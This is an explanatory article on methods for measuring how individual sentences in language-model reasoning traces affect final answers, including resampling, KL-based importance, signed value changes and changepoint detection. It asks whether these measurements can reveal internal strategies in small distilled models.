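# Whether step-level reasoning traces reveal internal strategies in language models

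## Reasoning traces, distilled models and what "internal strategy" can mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, often at great length, before it gives an answer. This written work is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Reasoning traces look much like a person's scratch paper, with plans, calculations, expressions of doubt and restarts, all in ordinary language.

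Researchers already rely on reasoning traces in safety work, although *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) warns that the written reasoning may not match the reasoning inside the network. Instead of simply reading a trace, researchers can experiment on it by cutting it into steps, measuring how much each step changes the final answer, and comparing models by the resulting scores. Some then interpret differences in the scores as differences in how the models think. Whether that interpretation is correct depends partly on the measurements, and partly on what counts as a step and what "strategy" means.

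### One trace is one draw

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network takes in everything written so far and computes a score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, which in the Qwen3 models has about 150,000 entries. A formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sampling software draws one token at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the calculation starts over for the next position. The temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. Two candidates with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent at $T=1$ have probabilities of about 80 and 20 percent at $T=0.6$. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which introduced the two model families, both use $T=0.6$. Both teams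 also sample only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent.

Chance therefore affects every token in a trace, and traces are long. Bogdan and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model, averaged 4,208 tokens, or 144 sentences, on ten hard maths problems. A different token early on, such as "Alternatively" instead of "So", can change the rest of the trace. Always choosing the most likely token would remove the randomness, but DeepSeek-AI found that this made long outputs more repetitive and made scores vary considerably between saved versions of a model.

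Repeated samples from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a much smaller model, often end in different answers. DeepSeek-AI drew 64 samples per problem on AIME 2024, a set of American high-school competition problems. A single sample was right 28.9 percent of the time on average, while the most common of the 64 answers was right on 52.7 percent of the problems. The ratio of these figures is 0.55, so even on the problems where the most common answer was correct, roughly 45 percent or more of the individual traces must have ended in a different one. A single trace is therefore a poor guide to what this model usually answers, and there is little reason to expect it to be a better guide to how the model usually reaches that answer.

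An invented grade-school problem helps to fix the remaining terms. A baker makes 3 dozen rolls and sells 20. How many remain? A small model might produce the following trace, here cut into sentences:

1. I need to find how many rolls remain after the sale.
2. First I'll turn the dozens into rolls, then take away the 20 that the baker sold.
3. Three dozen is 3 × 12 = 32, and 32 − 20 = 12.
4. Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, not 32.
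5. So 36 − 20 = 16 rolls remain.

Each sentence is one step. A prefix is the problem plus all steps up to a given point, so the prefix after step 3 contains the problem, the plan and the wrong total. A rollout is one continuation sampled from a prefix through to a final answer. Steps 4 and 5, with the answer 16, are one rollout from the prefix after step 3. Another might contain no correction and end with 12. Bogdan and colleagues sample 100 rollouts at each sentence, which gives a distribution of answers for every point in the trace.

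### Where to cut

Nothing in a trace marks where one piece of reasoning ends and the next begins. DeepSeek-AI faced this problem when it tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the attempt was unsuccessful, and the first limitation it gives is that a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning.

Tokens are the smallest available unit, and they match how the model generates text, since it samples each one separately. Splitting a trace into tokens can locate the exact word at which two continuations diverge. But most tokens mean little alone. In step 3, for example, the "32" matters a great deal and the "and" hardly at all. Working with tokens also takes much more computation. With 100 rollouts per unit, a trace of 4,208 tokens would need about 420,000 continuations, compared with about 14,400 for its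 144 sentences.

Paragraphs take even less work to use, and they keep a long calculation in one piece, but they merge steps that have opposite effects. The baker's trace would make a single paragraph, and a single score for it would hide that step 3 introduces an error and step 4 removes it. Paragraph breaks may also partly reflect filtering, since DeepSeek-AI removed traces with long paragraphs when it assembled the training data for its small models.

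Bogdan and colleagues divide traces into sentences. They argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to conflate several steps, and that sentences often match the steps a language model identifies when asked to divide up a trace. This seems a reasonable compromise, though one sentence can still combine several operations. Step 3, for example, contains a recalled fact (a dozen is twelve), a multiplication and a subtraction. If that sentence turned out to have a large effect on the answer, the measurement would not show which operation was responsible.

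Others cut at particular words. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) starts a new "subthought" at each transition marker, a word or phrase from a fixed list that often signals reflection, correction or a change of approach. A trace without any marker counts as one subthought. *When2Think* (2026) divides a trace into longer "thoughts", separated by markers such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and divides each thought into shorter steps. A cut at "Wait" would divide the baker's trace into two pieces, steps 1 to 3 and steps 4 to 5.

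How researchers divide a trace into steps affects comparisons between models, because the average effect per step depends partly on punctuation and vocabulary. If each sentence counts as a step and one model tends to write shorter sentences than another, the same calculation will fill more steps in its traces, and each step may appear to contribute less. If traces are divided at marker words, the number of steps depends directly on how often a model writes "Wait".

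### Labels for what a step does

Once a trace is split into sentences, researchers usually want to know which types of sentence have large effects. Bogdan and colleagues use eight functional labels, adapted from an earlier scheme by Constantin Venhoff and co-workers. The examples below all come from the baker's problem.

| Label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates or parses the problem | "I need to find how many rolls remain after the sale." |
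| Plan generation | States or chooses a course of action | "First I'll turn the dozens into rolls…" |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or formula without calculating | "A dozen is 12." |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates symbols | "3 × 12 = 36." |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates, backtracks | "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, not 32." |
| Result consolidation | Gathers intermediate results | "So there were 36 rolls and 20 are gone." |
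| Self checking | Verifies an earlier step | "Check: 16 + 20 = 36, as it should be." |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | "The answer is 16." |

In the 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of the ten problems, active computation accounts for 32.7 percent of sentences, fact retrieval for 20.1 percent, plan generation for 15.5 percent and uncertainty management for 14.0 percent. Problem setup accounts for only 2.4 percent and final answer emission for 0.7 percent. The model solved each of these problems between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so there is no reason to expect the same mix on easy arithmetic.

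A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, read each trace and labelled its sentences. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 to apply the same scheme to influential sentences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces, on general-knowledge questions as well as maths. Many sentences are easy to place, but step 5 of the baker's trace calculates, sums up and states the answer. GPT-4o's instructions allowed more than one label per sentence, but the analysis puts each sentence in a single category. More importantly, a label describes what a sentence appears to do in the text. "Plan generation" means that the sentence reads like a plan, which does not establish that the network is doing anything we should call planning at that point.

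### The training of two small models

Large reasoning models are expensive to run and experiment on, and much step-level research uses small ones. Developers often make these by distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model to reproduce the traces or outputs of a stronger "teacher".

DeepSeek-AI made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen Team had specialised for mathematics, on about 800,000 samples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning samples from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-AI generated several attempts per problem and kept only those that reached a correct answer. The other 200,000 samples covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. The nearly 400,000 maths samples averaged about 6,100 tokens each.

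The fine-tuning itself is simple. For each question $q$ and each teacher text with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the procedure adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

which makes every next token of the teacher's text more probable. DeepSeek-AI went through the data two to three times and stopped there. It gave the student no reinforcement learning, the type of training that rewards a model for good results on its own attempts and that had produced the teacher's reasoning ability. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, such a stage could have raised performance substantially, but the aim was to show what distillation alone can do.

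Qwen3-0.6B acquired its reasoning through distillation, although its name does not include the word "distill". According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen Team used reinforcement learning on its largest models and "strong-to-weak distillation" on the lightweight ones, including the 0.6B model. In the first phase, the student trains on teacher outputs, some with a reasoning trace and some without. In the second phase, the student writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities closer to those that a teacher, Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, assigns to the same text. It does this by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

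Both models are therefore distilled reasoning models, so comparing them cannot show what distillation itself changes. They also differ in most other ways. One has more than twice as many parameters as the other, and their teachers come from different companies. DeepSeek's student trained only on text it had not generated, mostly traces with correct answers, while Qwen's student also received token-by-token correction on its own text, including its mistakes. The two still share some ancestry, because the Qwen Team used its Qwen2.5-Math models to generate part of the mathematical text on which it pre-trained Qwen3. If the two behave differently, comparing this one pair cannot show which of their differences is the cause.

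The training history also affects how much can be inferred from a trace's tone. Before the main reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, human annotators rewrote sample traces in a conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more in the same style. DeepSeek-AI wanted the first person used throughout. Some of the apparent personality in the student's traces may come from that decision. It is harder to determine how much of a teacher's way of working the student learns as well as its phrasing, and doing so requires looking inside the network.

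### Three claims in one word

"The model uses strategy X" can describe the text a model writes, its habits, or its internal mechanism. Papers on reasoning models switch freely between these meanings.

The word "strategy" can describe a text, meaning that a particular trace follows a recognisable approach. *When2Think* uses the word this way when it defines a thought as a stretch of reasoning that follows one line of argument or one "problem-solving strategy". The baker's trace converts units, subtracts, and corrects a slip. Anyone can confirm this by reading the trace, but it doesn't show what the next trace will look like.

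An "internal strategy" can mean a habit, a pattern that recurs across many traces and many problems. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an example in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Three experts drew up a list of reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The paper calls this a "reflective strategy", but it measured only how often the words appeared. Responses also grew much longer over the same period, so part of the rise may simply reflect longer texts. Still, the counts are evidence of a real change in what the model tends to write, which no single trace could provide.

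As a statement about a mechanism, the claim concerns the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes text. An internal strategy in this sense is a stable process inside the model that selects how it tackles a problem. Word counts cannot establish one, because models with different mechanisms can use a word equally often. For example, two models might both write "Wait" after one calculation in five. In one, the activations might encode that a sum is wrong, which makes the word more likely. The other might have learned to write the word at about that rate from its training text, and write it after correct and incorrect sums alike. Testing whether "Wait" follows errors more often than correct results would help, but direct evidence has to come from the activations. Bogdan and colleagues cite some such evidence, from work that found directions in a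 model's activations associated with planning and with backtracking. Researchers can use these directions to steer the model's behaviour.

The distinction matters for a comparison of the two small models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems much like the baker's. Both models received the same problems under the same sampling settings and prompt templates. *Understanding Model Reasoning Through Thought Anchors* claims that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reasons in a "consistent" way and Qwen3-0.6B in a more "exploratory" one, and that the effects of individual steps on the answer reveal the difference. The question is whether such effects can show that two networks work differently inside, or only that they tend to produce different text.

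## How resampling measures a step's effect on the answer

A step affects the answer if the model's answers would be different without it. To measure this, an experimenter compares answers from traces that contain the step with answers from traces that do not. The second set is harder to produce because the experimenter must decide how to handle the missing step. They can omit it and ask for the answer immediately, or let the model write something else in its place. The same step can have a large measured effect with one method and almost none with the other.

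### Forcing an early answer

The older approach removes steps without replacing them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to look for post-hoc reasoning, which is text a model writes when its conclusion is already settled. An assistant model with 175 billion parameters wrote a chain of thought, four sentences long on average, and then answered a multiple-choice question. The researchers cut the text off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer again. If the model gives the same answer however early the cut comes, the missing sentences did not change it.

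How often the chain of thought changed the answer depended heavily on the questions. It did so less than 10 percent of the time on three collections of school-level science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems. How often it changed the answer did not predict how much it improved accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil-service examination, it changed the answer more often than on any other task except algebra, but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

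Bogdan and colleagues turned the same idea into a score for single sentences. After each sentence they appended the opening words of a final answer, drew 100 completions, and compared the answers with those from one sentence earlier. This forces the model to answer before it has done the remaining work. After step 2, for instance, the baker's trace contains a plan but no numbers. A small model that has to answer at that point may guess no better than it would after step 1. The plan would then score near zero and the whole effect would be attributed to the calculation, even if the plan had made the calculation almost certain to follow.

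One trace in *Thought Anchors* shows this. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and the conversion, which continues through sentence 41, leads to the correct answer of 19. When the model continues freely after sentence 13, its accuracy is far higher than when it continues from just before that sentence. When it has to answer immediately after sentence 13, it hasn't converted anything yet, and the forced answers don't reflect the change in approach at all.

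Letting the model finish its reasoning avoids this problem. In a second test, Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a faulty version and had the model continue from there. By their measure, the reasoning had more influence in this test than under truncation on all eight sets of questions. But a version of the model without the assistant training wrote the faulty sentences, so the test shows how a model reacts to an error it might never have made itself.

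### Letting the model write something else

In resampling, the model writes the replacement for a step, so all the text is on-policy, meaning that the model would plausibly produce it at that point. For a sentence $S_i$, Bogdan and colleagues sample 100 rollouts from the prefix that ends just before it and 100 from the prefix that includes it. In the first batch, the model writes a sentence $T_i$, which may be $S_i$ again, and continues to an answer, while in the second it continues from $S_i$.

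Researchers first used this kind of resampling on single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for "forking tokens", where sampling a different token leads to a very different outcome. At each position in a text written by GPT-3.5, they tried up to ten alternative tokens that the model had given a probability of at least 5 percent, and sampled 30 continuations from each. In one text about a film actress, the right name remained the most common outcome until the model wrote another woman's first name, after which nearly all continuations ended in the wrong answer. Some forks were much harder to anticipate. In a GSM8K problem, two of them were opening parentheses around information that the answer did not need. Using a statistical test, the researchers found at least one abrupt change in outcomes in 27 percent of the GSM8K texts,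 although the sample contained only 30 problems. Analyzing each text required generating about a million tokens, even though these were ordinary chains of thought, much shorter than a reasoning model's traces.

For sentences, Bogdan and colleagues compare the answers of the two batches by their KL divergence and call the result resampling importance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

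Here $P(a)$ is the share of rollouts that end in answer $a$ when the model starts just before the sentence, and $Q(a)$ is the share when the sentence is in place. Suppose that before step 3 of the baker's trace, 70 percent of rollouts end in 16 and 30 percent in 12, and that the wrong total in step 3 changes these shares to 20 and 80 percent. With natural logarithms, the importance of step 3 is $0.7\log(0.7/0.2)+0.3\log(0.3/0.8)\approx 0.58$.

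In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to this measure. First, it doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt. A step that raises the share of correct answers from 30 to 80 percent also scores 0.58, so a bad slip and an excellent correction can get the same score. Second, shifts among irrelevant answers inflate it. Suppose a step leaves the share of correct answers at 20 percent, but the share for one wrong answer, 12, falls from 70 to 10 percent while the share for another, 28, rises from 10 to 70 percent. The score is then about 1.17, twice that of the slip in step 3.

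Whether the second property is a fault depends on the research question. A step that moves a model from one wrong answer to another has changed the course of its reasoning, and a measure of correctness alone would miss this. KL divergence also doesn't require an answer key. However, it is awkward for comparing models, because it can be higher for a model that spreads its errors over many different answers than for one that always makes the same error.

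### Requiring a different meaning

If the model rewrites almost the same sentence every time, the two batches barely differ, and resampling importance comes out low whatever the sentence contributes. Bogdan and colleagues therefore add a filter. They keep only those rollouts in which the replacement $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, written $T_i\not\approx S_i$, and call the outcome counterfactual importance:

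$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

$A'$ is the answer from a rollout that starts before the sentence, and $A$ is the answer from one that starts after it. A small embedding model converts each sentence to a list of 384 numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, and two sentences count as different if it is below 0.8. Because that threshold is the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, about half of all replacements pass the filter, however similar they are to the originals. Cosine similarity is also a rough guide to meaning in arithmetic. "Three dozen is 36" and "three dozen is 32" share nearly all their words, and an embedding model may well put them close together, although only the first leads to the right answer.

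In the base-16 number example, Bogdan and colleagues list five of the sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two start converting the number, and both lead to the right answer. The other three, including one that turns the first digit into 0110, lead to a wrong answer. The filtered comparison works as intended here because the model can continue in several different directions.

Resampling works badly where the model has only one plausible next step, because the filter removes replacements that mean the same as the original sentence. If 97 of 100 replacements repeat the original in other words, only three rollouts remain, and the estimated share of correct answers can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten differing replacements, and Du and colleagues make the same criticism. Replacements for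 plans and expressions of doubt often differ in meaning from the original, but replacements for calculations do so less often, so the filter leaves the least data for calculations.

### Plans and doubts against calculations

*Thought Anchors* applied both forced answers and resampling to the same 20 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, so its results show how much the choice of method matters. Bogdan and colleagues found ten problems of suitable difficulty by running the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They left out the end of each trace, starting where more than 98 percent of rollouts gave the same answer.

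Under forced answers, active computation had the largest effect of the common sentence types. Under counterfactual importance, plan generation and uncertainty management ranked above active computation and fact retrieval. Among the rarer types, problem setup scored moderately high, self checking lower, and final answer emission lowest. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that sentences which organise the work steer a trace, and that many calculations only carry out what an earlier sentence has determined. This would explain how both rankings can hold, since a calculation supplies the number that a forced answer needs, but by the time it appears, the model would have performed it in nearly every rollout anyway.

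This account is plausible, but the evidence is thin in places. It comes from 20 traces on ten problems, all chosen because the outcome was uncertain, so it is weak evidence about problems that a model nearly always solves. A sentence's position may also affect its score, because more answers are still open early in a trace, and hardly anything can change by the time the model states its final answer. The comparison also depends on the type of sentence. When the model resamples a calculation, it usually writes another calculation, but when it resamples a plan, it often writes a different type of sentence. A plan's score therefore reflects the difference between planning and doing something else, while a calculation's score mostly reflects the difference between one calculation and another.

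Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the same problems and settings and again ten correct and ten incorrect traces. Plans and expressions of doubt still ranked above calculations and recalled facts, which they take as a sign that the pattern holds beyond one model. The two models have different base networks, but both learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the agreement could come from the shared teacher. Du and colleagues studied reasoning traces from Qwen3-1.7B, which has a different teacher, and found that computation, along with uncertainty management, was among the types of step most often decisive for a correct answer.

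### The signed change in value

The simplest measure drops the full distribution and follows a single answer. The value of a prefix, $V$, is the probability that a rollout from it ends in the chosen answer, and the step effect is the difference that the step makes to it:

$$\text{effect}=V(\text{prefix}+\text{step})-V(\text{prefix})$$

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this quantity the advantage, and Du and colleagues propose it as the definition of a step's importance. To estimate it, they sample rollouts from each prefix and take the fraction that end in the chosen answer. The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one that the trace itself reached. With invented values, the baker's trace might look like this, where the chosen answer is 16:

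| Step | Value before | Value after | Step effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2. Makes a plan | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 3. Calculates 32 instead of 36 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4. Corrects 32 to 36 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| 5. Gives the answer 16 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 |

Unlike KL divergence, the step effect separates the slip from the correction, and it ignores movement between wrong answers.

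A step can have an effect of zero even when the model needs it to reach the answer. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a model always evaluates correctly. The model has to work out the parts to get the whole, and a wrong part could spoil the result. But since it is certain to get each part right, the value is 1 both before and after the step. Similarly, a stronger model working on the baker's problem would always find that three dozen is 36, so the sentence in which it did so would have no measurable effect.

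A formula that Du and colleagues derive makes the reason clear. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a given step at this point, and let $V_{\text{other}}$ be the average value after the steps it might write instead. The value before the step is a weighted average of the two possibilities:

$$V(\text{prefix})=p\,V(\text{prefix}+\text{step})+(1-p)\,V_{\text{other}}$$

Subtracting this from the value after the step gives

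$$\text{effect}=(1-p)\,\big[V(\text{prefix}+\text{step})-V_{\text{other}}\big].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between taking a step and not taking it, which is what people would usually mean by the step's effect. The step effect multiplies this difference by $1-p$. If the model takes a step 97 percent of the time, and doing anything else would lower its chance of success by 67 percentage points, the step effect is only 0.02. No step can have an effect larger than $1-p$ in either direction. Du and colleagues see this as appropriate, since a step that the model was bound to take adds nothing to a prediction of its answer. But it means that small effects throughout a trace may arise either because the text is irrelevant to the answer or because the model reliably takes the steps it needs to reach the answer.

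A step's effect also depends on what the model can do afterwards. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), about a Microsoft language model, describes the same difference in value for single tokens and calls a token pivotal when the difference is large. It notes that pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, the model can clear the fractions in an equation either by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often after cross-multiplying. Another model might do equally well with either, in which case the same words would have no effect. So if a step affects two models differently, the models may differ in how well they carry out a method rather than in how they choose one.

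Phi-4's developers wanted pivotal tokens as training examples, in which the model learns to prefer one token over another. Since estimating a value for every token is expensive, they devised a search:

1. Estimate the probability of success before and after the whole response.
2. If the two differ by less than a set threshold, look no further in this stretch of text.
3. Otherwise cut the stretch in two, and repeat the comparison for each part.
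4. When a stretch has shrunk to a single token and the difference is still large, record the token as pivotal.

The developers used only questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* notes that the search finds every pivotal token only if the probability of success moves more or less steadily in one direction. The baker's trace shows why, if we apply the search to steps with a threshold of 0.25. The whole trace raises the value by 0.4, so the search divides it into steps 1 to 2, which it drops, and steps 3 to 5, which raise the value by 0.3. It then divides steps 3 to 5 into steps 3 to 4 and step 5. The value rises only from 0.7 to 0.9 over steps 3 to 4, so the search stops there and misses the two largest effects in the trace. Reasoning models often make slips and quickly correct them,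 and the search is likely to miss these.

### Why the average effect is zero

The effects in the table add up to 0.4, which is also the difference between the final value, 1, and the initial value, 0.6. This is no accident. If $V_0$ is the value before the first step and $V_t$ the value after step $t$, then in the sum over a trace of $T$ steps every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

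$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t-V_{t-1})=V_T-V_0$$

When the trace is complete, its answer is fixed, so $V_T$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The effects therefore add up to $1-V_0$ in every correct trace and to $-V_0$ in every incorrect one. Two correct traces for the same problem have the same total, even if one includes a major reversal and the other only routine arithmetic.

Over all the traces that a model would write, the totals cancel. The model produces a correct trace with probability $V_0$ and an incorrect one with probability $1-V_0$, so the expected total is

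$$V_0(1-V_0)-(1-V_0)V_0=0.$$

With $V_0=0.6$, this is $0.6\times0.4-0.4\times0.6=0$. The result is also zero for a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time and for one that succeeds 95 percent of the time. The average signed step effect, taken over all steps of a large, unselected sample of a model's own traces, therefore cannot be used to distinguish models.

When the average step effect clearly differs from zero, the cause is usually how the traces were selected or how the average was calculated. Suppose only correct traces are scored, each ten steps long, from two models that solve the problem 30 percent and 90 percent of the time. The average step effects are 0.07 and 0.01, so the weaker model's steps appear seven times as effective, only because it started with a lower chance of success. Taking one correct and one incorrect trace per problem brings the average back to zero only if the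 model solves the problem exactly half the time. Even without selection, averaging within each trace and then across traces gives a positive result when incorrect traces are longer, because their negative total is spread over more steps. The average can also differ from zero if one model writes the steps and another writes the rollouts. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Peiyi Wang and co-workers for training process reward models that used two models in this way.

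A step's measured effect also depends on which answer's probability is tracked. Du and colleagues mostly track the answer the trace itself gave. That answer's probability is 1 at the end of every complete trace, so the effects of the steps add up to 1 minus its probability at the start. If a model answers 16 in 60 percent of traces and 12 in the rest, the average total is $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6=0.48$. This average differs between models, but it depends only on how widely their answers vary.

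Researchers can still compare the size of individual effects, where in a trace they occur, and which types of step have them. One type of step can have a positive average effect if others have a negative one. Signed averages over all steps are no use here, and absolute sizes or counts of large effects are sensitive to noise because random errors no longer cancel.

### How many rollouts are enough

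Suppose that a step has no effect and the true value is 0.5 both before and after it. With ten rollouts from each prefix, the two success counts will often differ by chance. Their difference has the same distribution as the number of heads in 20 coin tosses minus ten, so the probability that they differ by at most 1 is the probability of 9, 10 or 11 heads, which is about 0.497. In the other cases, about half, the step appears to change the value by 0.2 or more. With 100 rollouts from each prefix, a change that large corresponds to at least 120 or at most 80 heads in 200 tosses, which happens about 0.6 percent of the time.

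Traces are long, so even a low error rate can produce false effects. If the value of a 144-sentence trace stayed at 0.5 throughout, about 72 sentences would appear to have an effect of at least 0.2 with ten rollouts per prefix, and about one still would with 100. For smaller effects, a single comparison is unreliable even with 100 rollouts, because a step with no effect shows a change of at least 0.1 about 18 percent of the time.

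Noise can also make it look as if the model made an error and then corrected it. The rollouts after one step serve as the rollouts before the next, so if chance makes the estimate at one prefix too low, the step before it appears harmful and the step after it appears helpful by the same amount.

Noise also affects some models more than others, because the fraction of successes varies most when the true value is near 0.5 and least when it is near 0 or 1. With ten rollouts on each side, steps with no effect show an average absolute change of about 0.18 when the true value is 0.5, but only about 0.07 when it is 0.95. A model that solves a problem about half the time will therefore seem to take more influential steps than one that nearly always solves it, even if no step of either model matters. KL divergence has a related bias. It can never be negative, so chance differences between two samples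 of answers push it upwards.

### Pooling neighbouring steps

Increasing the number of rollouts would help, but it takes a lot of compute. Du and colleagues use 50 per step, and calculate that in the worst case, a change must be about 0.28 for a comparison between two such samples to detect it 80 percent of the time. Detecting a change of 0.1 that reliably would take around 392 rollouts per prefix. They instead assume that most steps don't change the value, so it stays level for a while, jumps, and stays level again. All rollouts within one level stretch then estimate the same number, so a stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts for that estimate.

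To find the jumps, they use changepoint detection, a family of statistical methods for locating abrupt changes in a series. Bigelow and colleagues had already applied one to their tokens, but they tracked the distance from the initial distribution of answers, which does not show whether the model is moving towards a particular answer. Du and colleagues apply the method to the value itself. For a stretch with $N$ rollouts, of which $K$ end in the chosen answer, the cost is

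$$-\big[K\log\hat p+(N-K)\log(1-\hat p)\big],\qquad \hat p=K/N,$$

which is low when a single probability fits the whole stretch well. An algorithm searches for the division of the trace with the lowest total cost, and adds a fixed penalty for every boundary. Without the penalty, it would place boundaries at random wiggles. Du and colleagues set its size by simulating traces in which nothing happens, and choose the smallest penalty that puts a boundary in no more than 2 percent of them.

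A boundary shows that the value changed, but the change may be small, so in a second stage they estimate its size. They first assume that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then use the counts on each side to calculate a posterior, a probability distribution for the true value given the data. They keep the boundary only if there is at least a 95 percent probability that the two values differ by more than 0.1. Suppose 25 of 50 rollouts succeed before a step and 35 of 50 after it. The apparent change is 0.2, but the probability that the true change exceeds 0.1 is only about 84 percent, so they drop the boundary. If ten prefixes on each side show the same proportions, the counts become 250 and 350 out of 500, the probability rises above 99.9 percent, and they keep the boundary.

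Finally, Du and colleagues discard a boundary if it could almost as well lie a step earlier or later, so that each remaining boundary identifies a single step. When they followed each trace's own answer, the algorithm found 17,310 boundaries. Of these, 10,061 met the size requirement, and 7,563 of those also met the position requirement. Du and colleagues call the steps at these 7,563 boundaries consequential.

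In simulations, this procedure found the exact step in roughly half the cases for a jump of 0.15, about three quarters for 0.2 and 96 percent for 0.3. It wrongly marked a step in fewer than 0.04 percent of flat traces, whereas testing each step separately did so in 14 to 25 percent. On real traces, half of the 50 rollouts were used to pick out steps and the other half to check them. Between 97 and 99 percent of the steps that the procedure marked as consequential passed this check, compared with 10 to 36 percent of those picked out by the separate tests. Many peaks in a plot of raw step effects would therefore probably disappear with a new set of rollouts.

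The procedure assumes that the value stays level for stretches between abrupt changes. When the value instead climbs gradually over five steps, the procedure still marks a single step as consequential in 81 percent of simulated cases, and credits it with a change that all five produced. Du and colleagues estimate that such climbs occur in a small minority of traces, but they found signs of them in up to 13 percent when Qwen3-1.7B wrote full reasoning traces, the highest rate in their data. The procedure also misses a change that reverses at the very next step, because every stretch must contain at least two prefixes. In the baker's trace, the value drops to 0.2 after the slip and recovers one sentence later, so the procedure would probably mark neither the slip nor the "Wait" that corrected it.

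## How influence from one step to another is measured

A step's effect on the answer does not show how the step produces that effect. The plan in step 2 of the baker's trace raises the value from 0.6 to 0.7, presumably because it makes the conversion in step 3 more likely, but the two values contain no information about step 3. To trace such links, Bogdan and colleagues measure the effect of one sentence on another by resampling, by examining which earlier sentences the network attends to, and by blocking that attention.

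### Whether a later sentence still appears

Resampling needs only a different outcome. Instead of recording the final answers, the researchers search each rollout for a particular later sentence $S_j$ from the original trace:

1. Collect the rollouts that keep the earlier sentence $S_i$, and those that start just before it.
2. In each rollout, find the sentence most similar to $S_j$. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.8, count $S_j$ as present.
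3. Subtract the share of rollouts that contain $S_j$ in the second batch from the share in the first.

If $T_i$ is again the sentence that the model writes in place of $S_i$, the score is

$$\text{importance}(S_i\to S_j)=P(S_j\text{ appears}\mid S_i)-P(S_j\text{ appears}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i).$$

A positive score means that $S_i$ makes $S_j$ more likely, and a negative score means less likely. The formula uses only replacements with a different meaning, although the pseudocode in *Thought Anchors* omits this condition.

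One trace concerns a book of 488 pages and asks how many more 4s than 8s its page numbers contain. Sentence 12 plans to count the 4s in the units place, and it raises the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Sentence 64 remarks that the difference seems large, and it raises the probability of five later checks by between 0.25 and 0.32. An example of a negative link starts at sentence 39, which adds up the 4s and makes a later check of the hundreds place less likely by 0.22. (Its total, 187, is one too low, because the model counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49.)

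Smaller scores are less reliable, because chance often produces differences of around 0.1 even with 100 rollouts in each batch. Bogdan and colleagues describe four influences on one sentence, ranging from 0.06 to 0.12, as sizeable, but some or all of these could be noise. A trace of 144 sentences has more than 10,000 sentence pairs, so some will score highly by chance.

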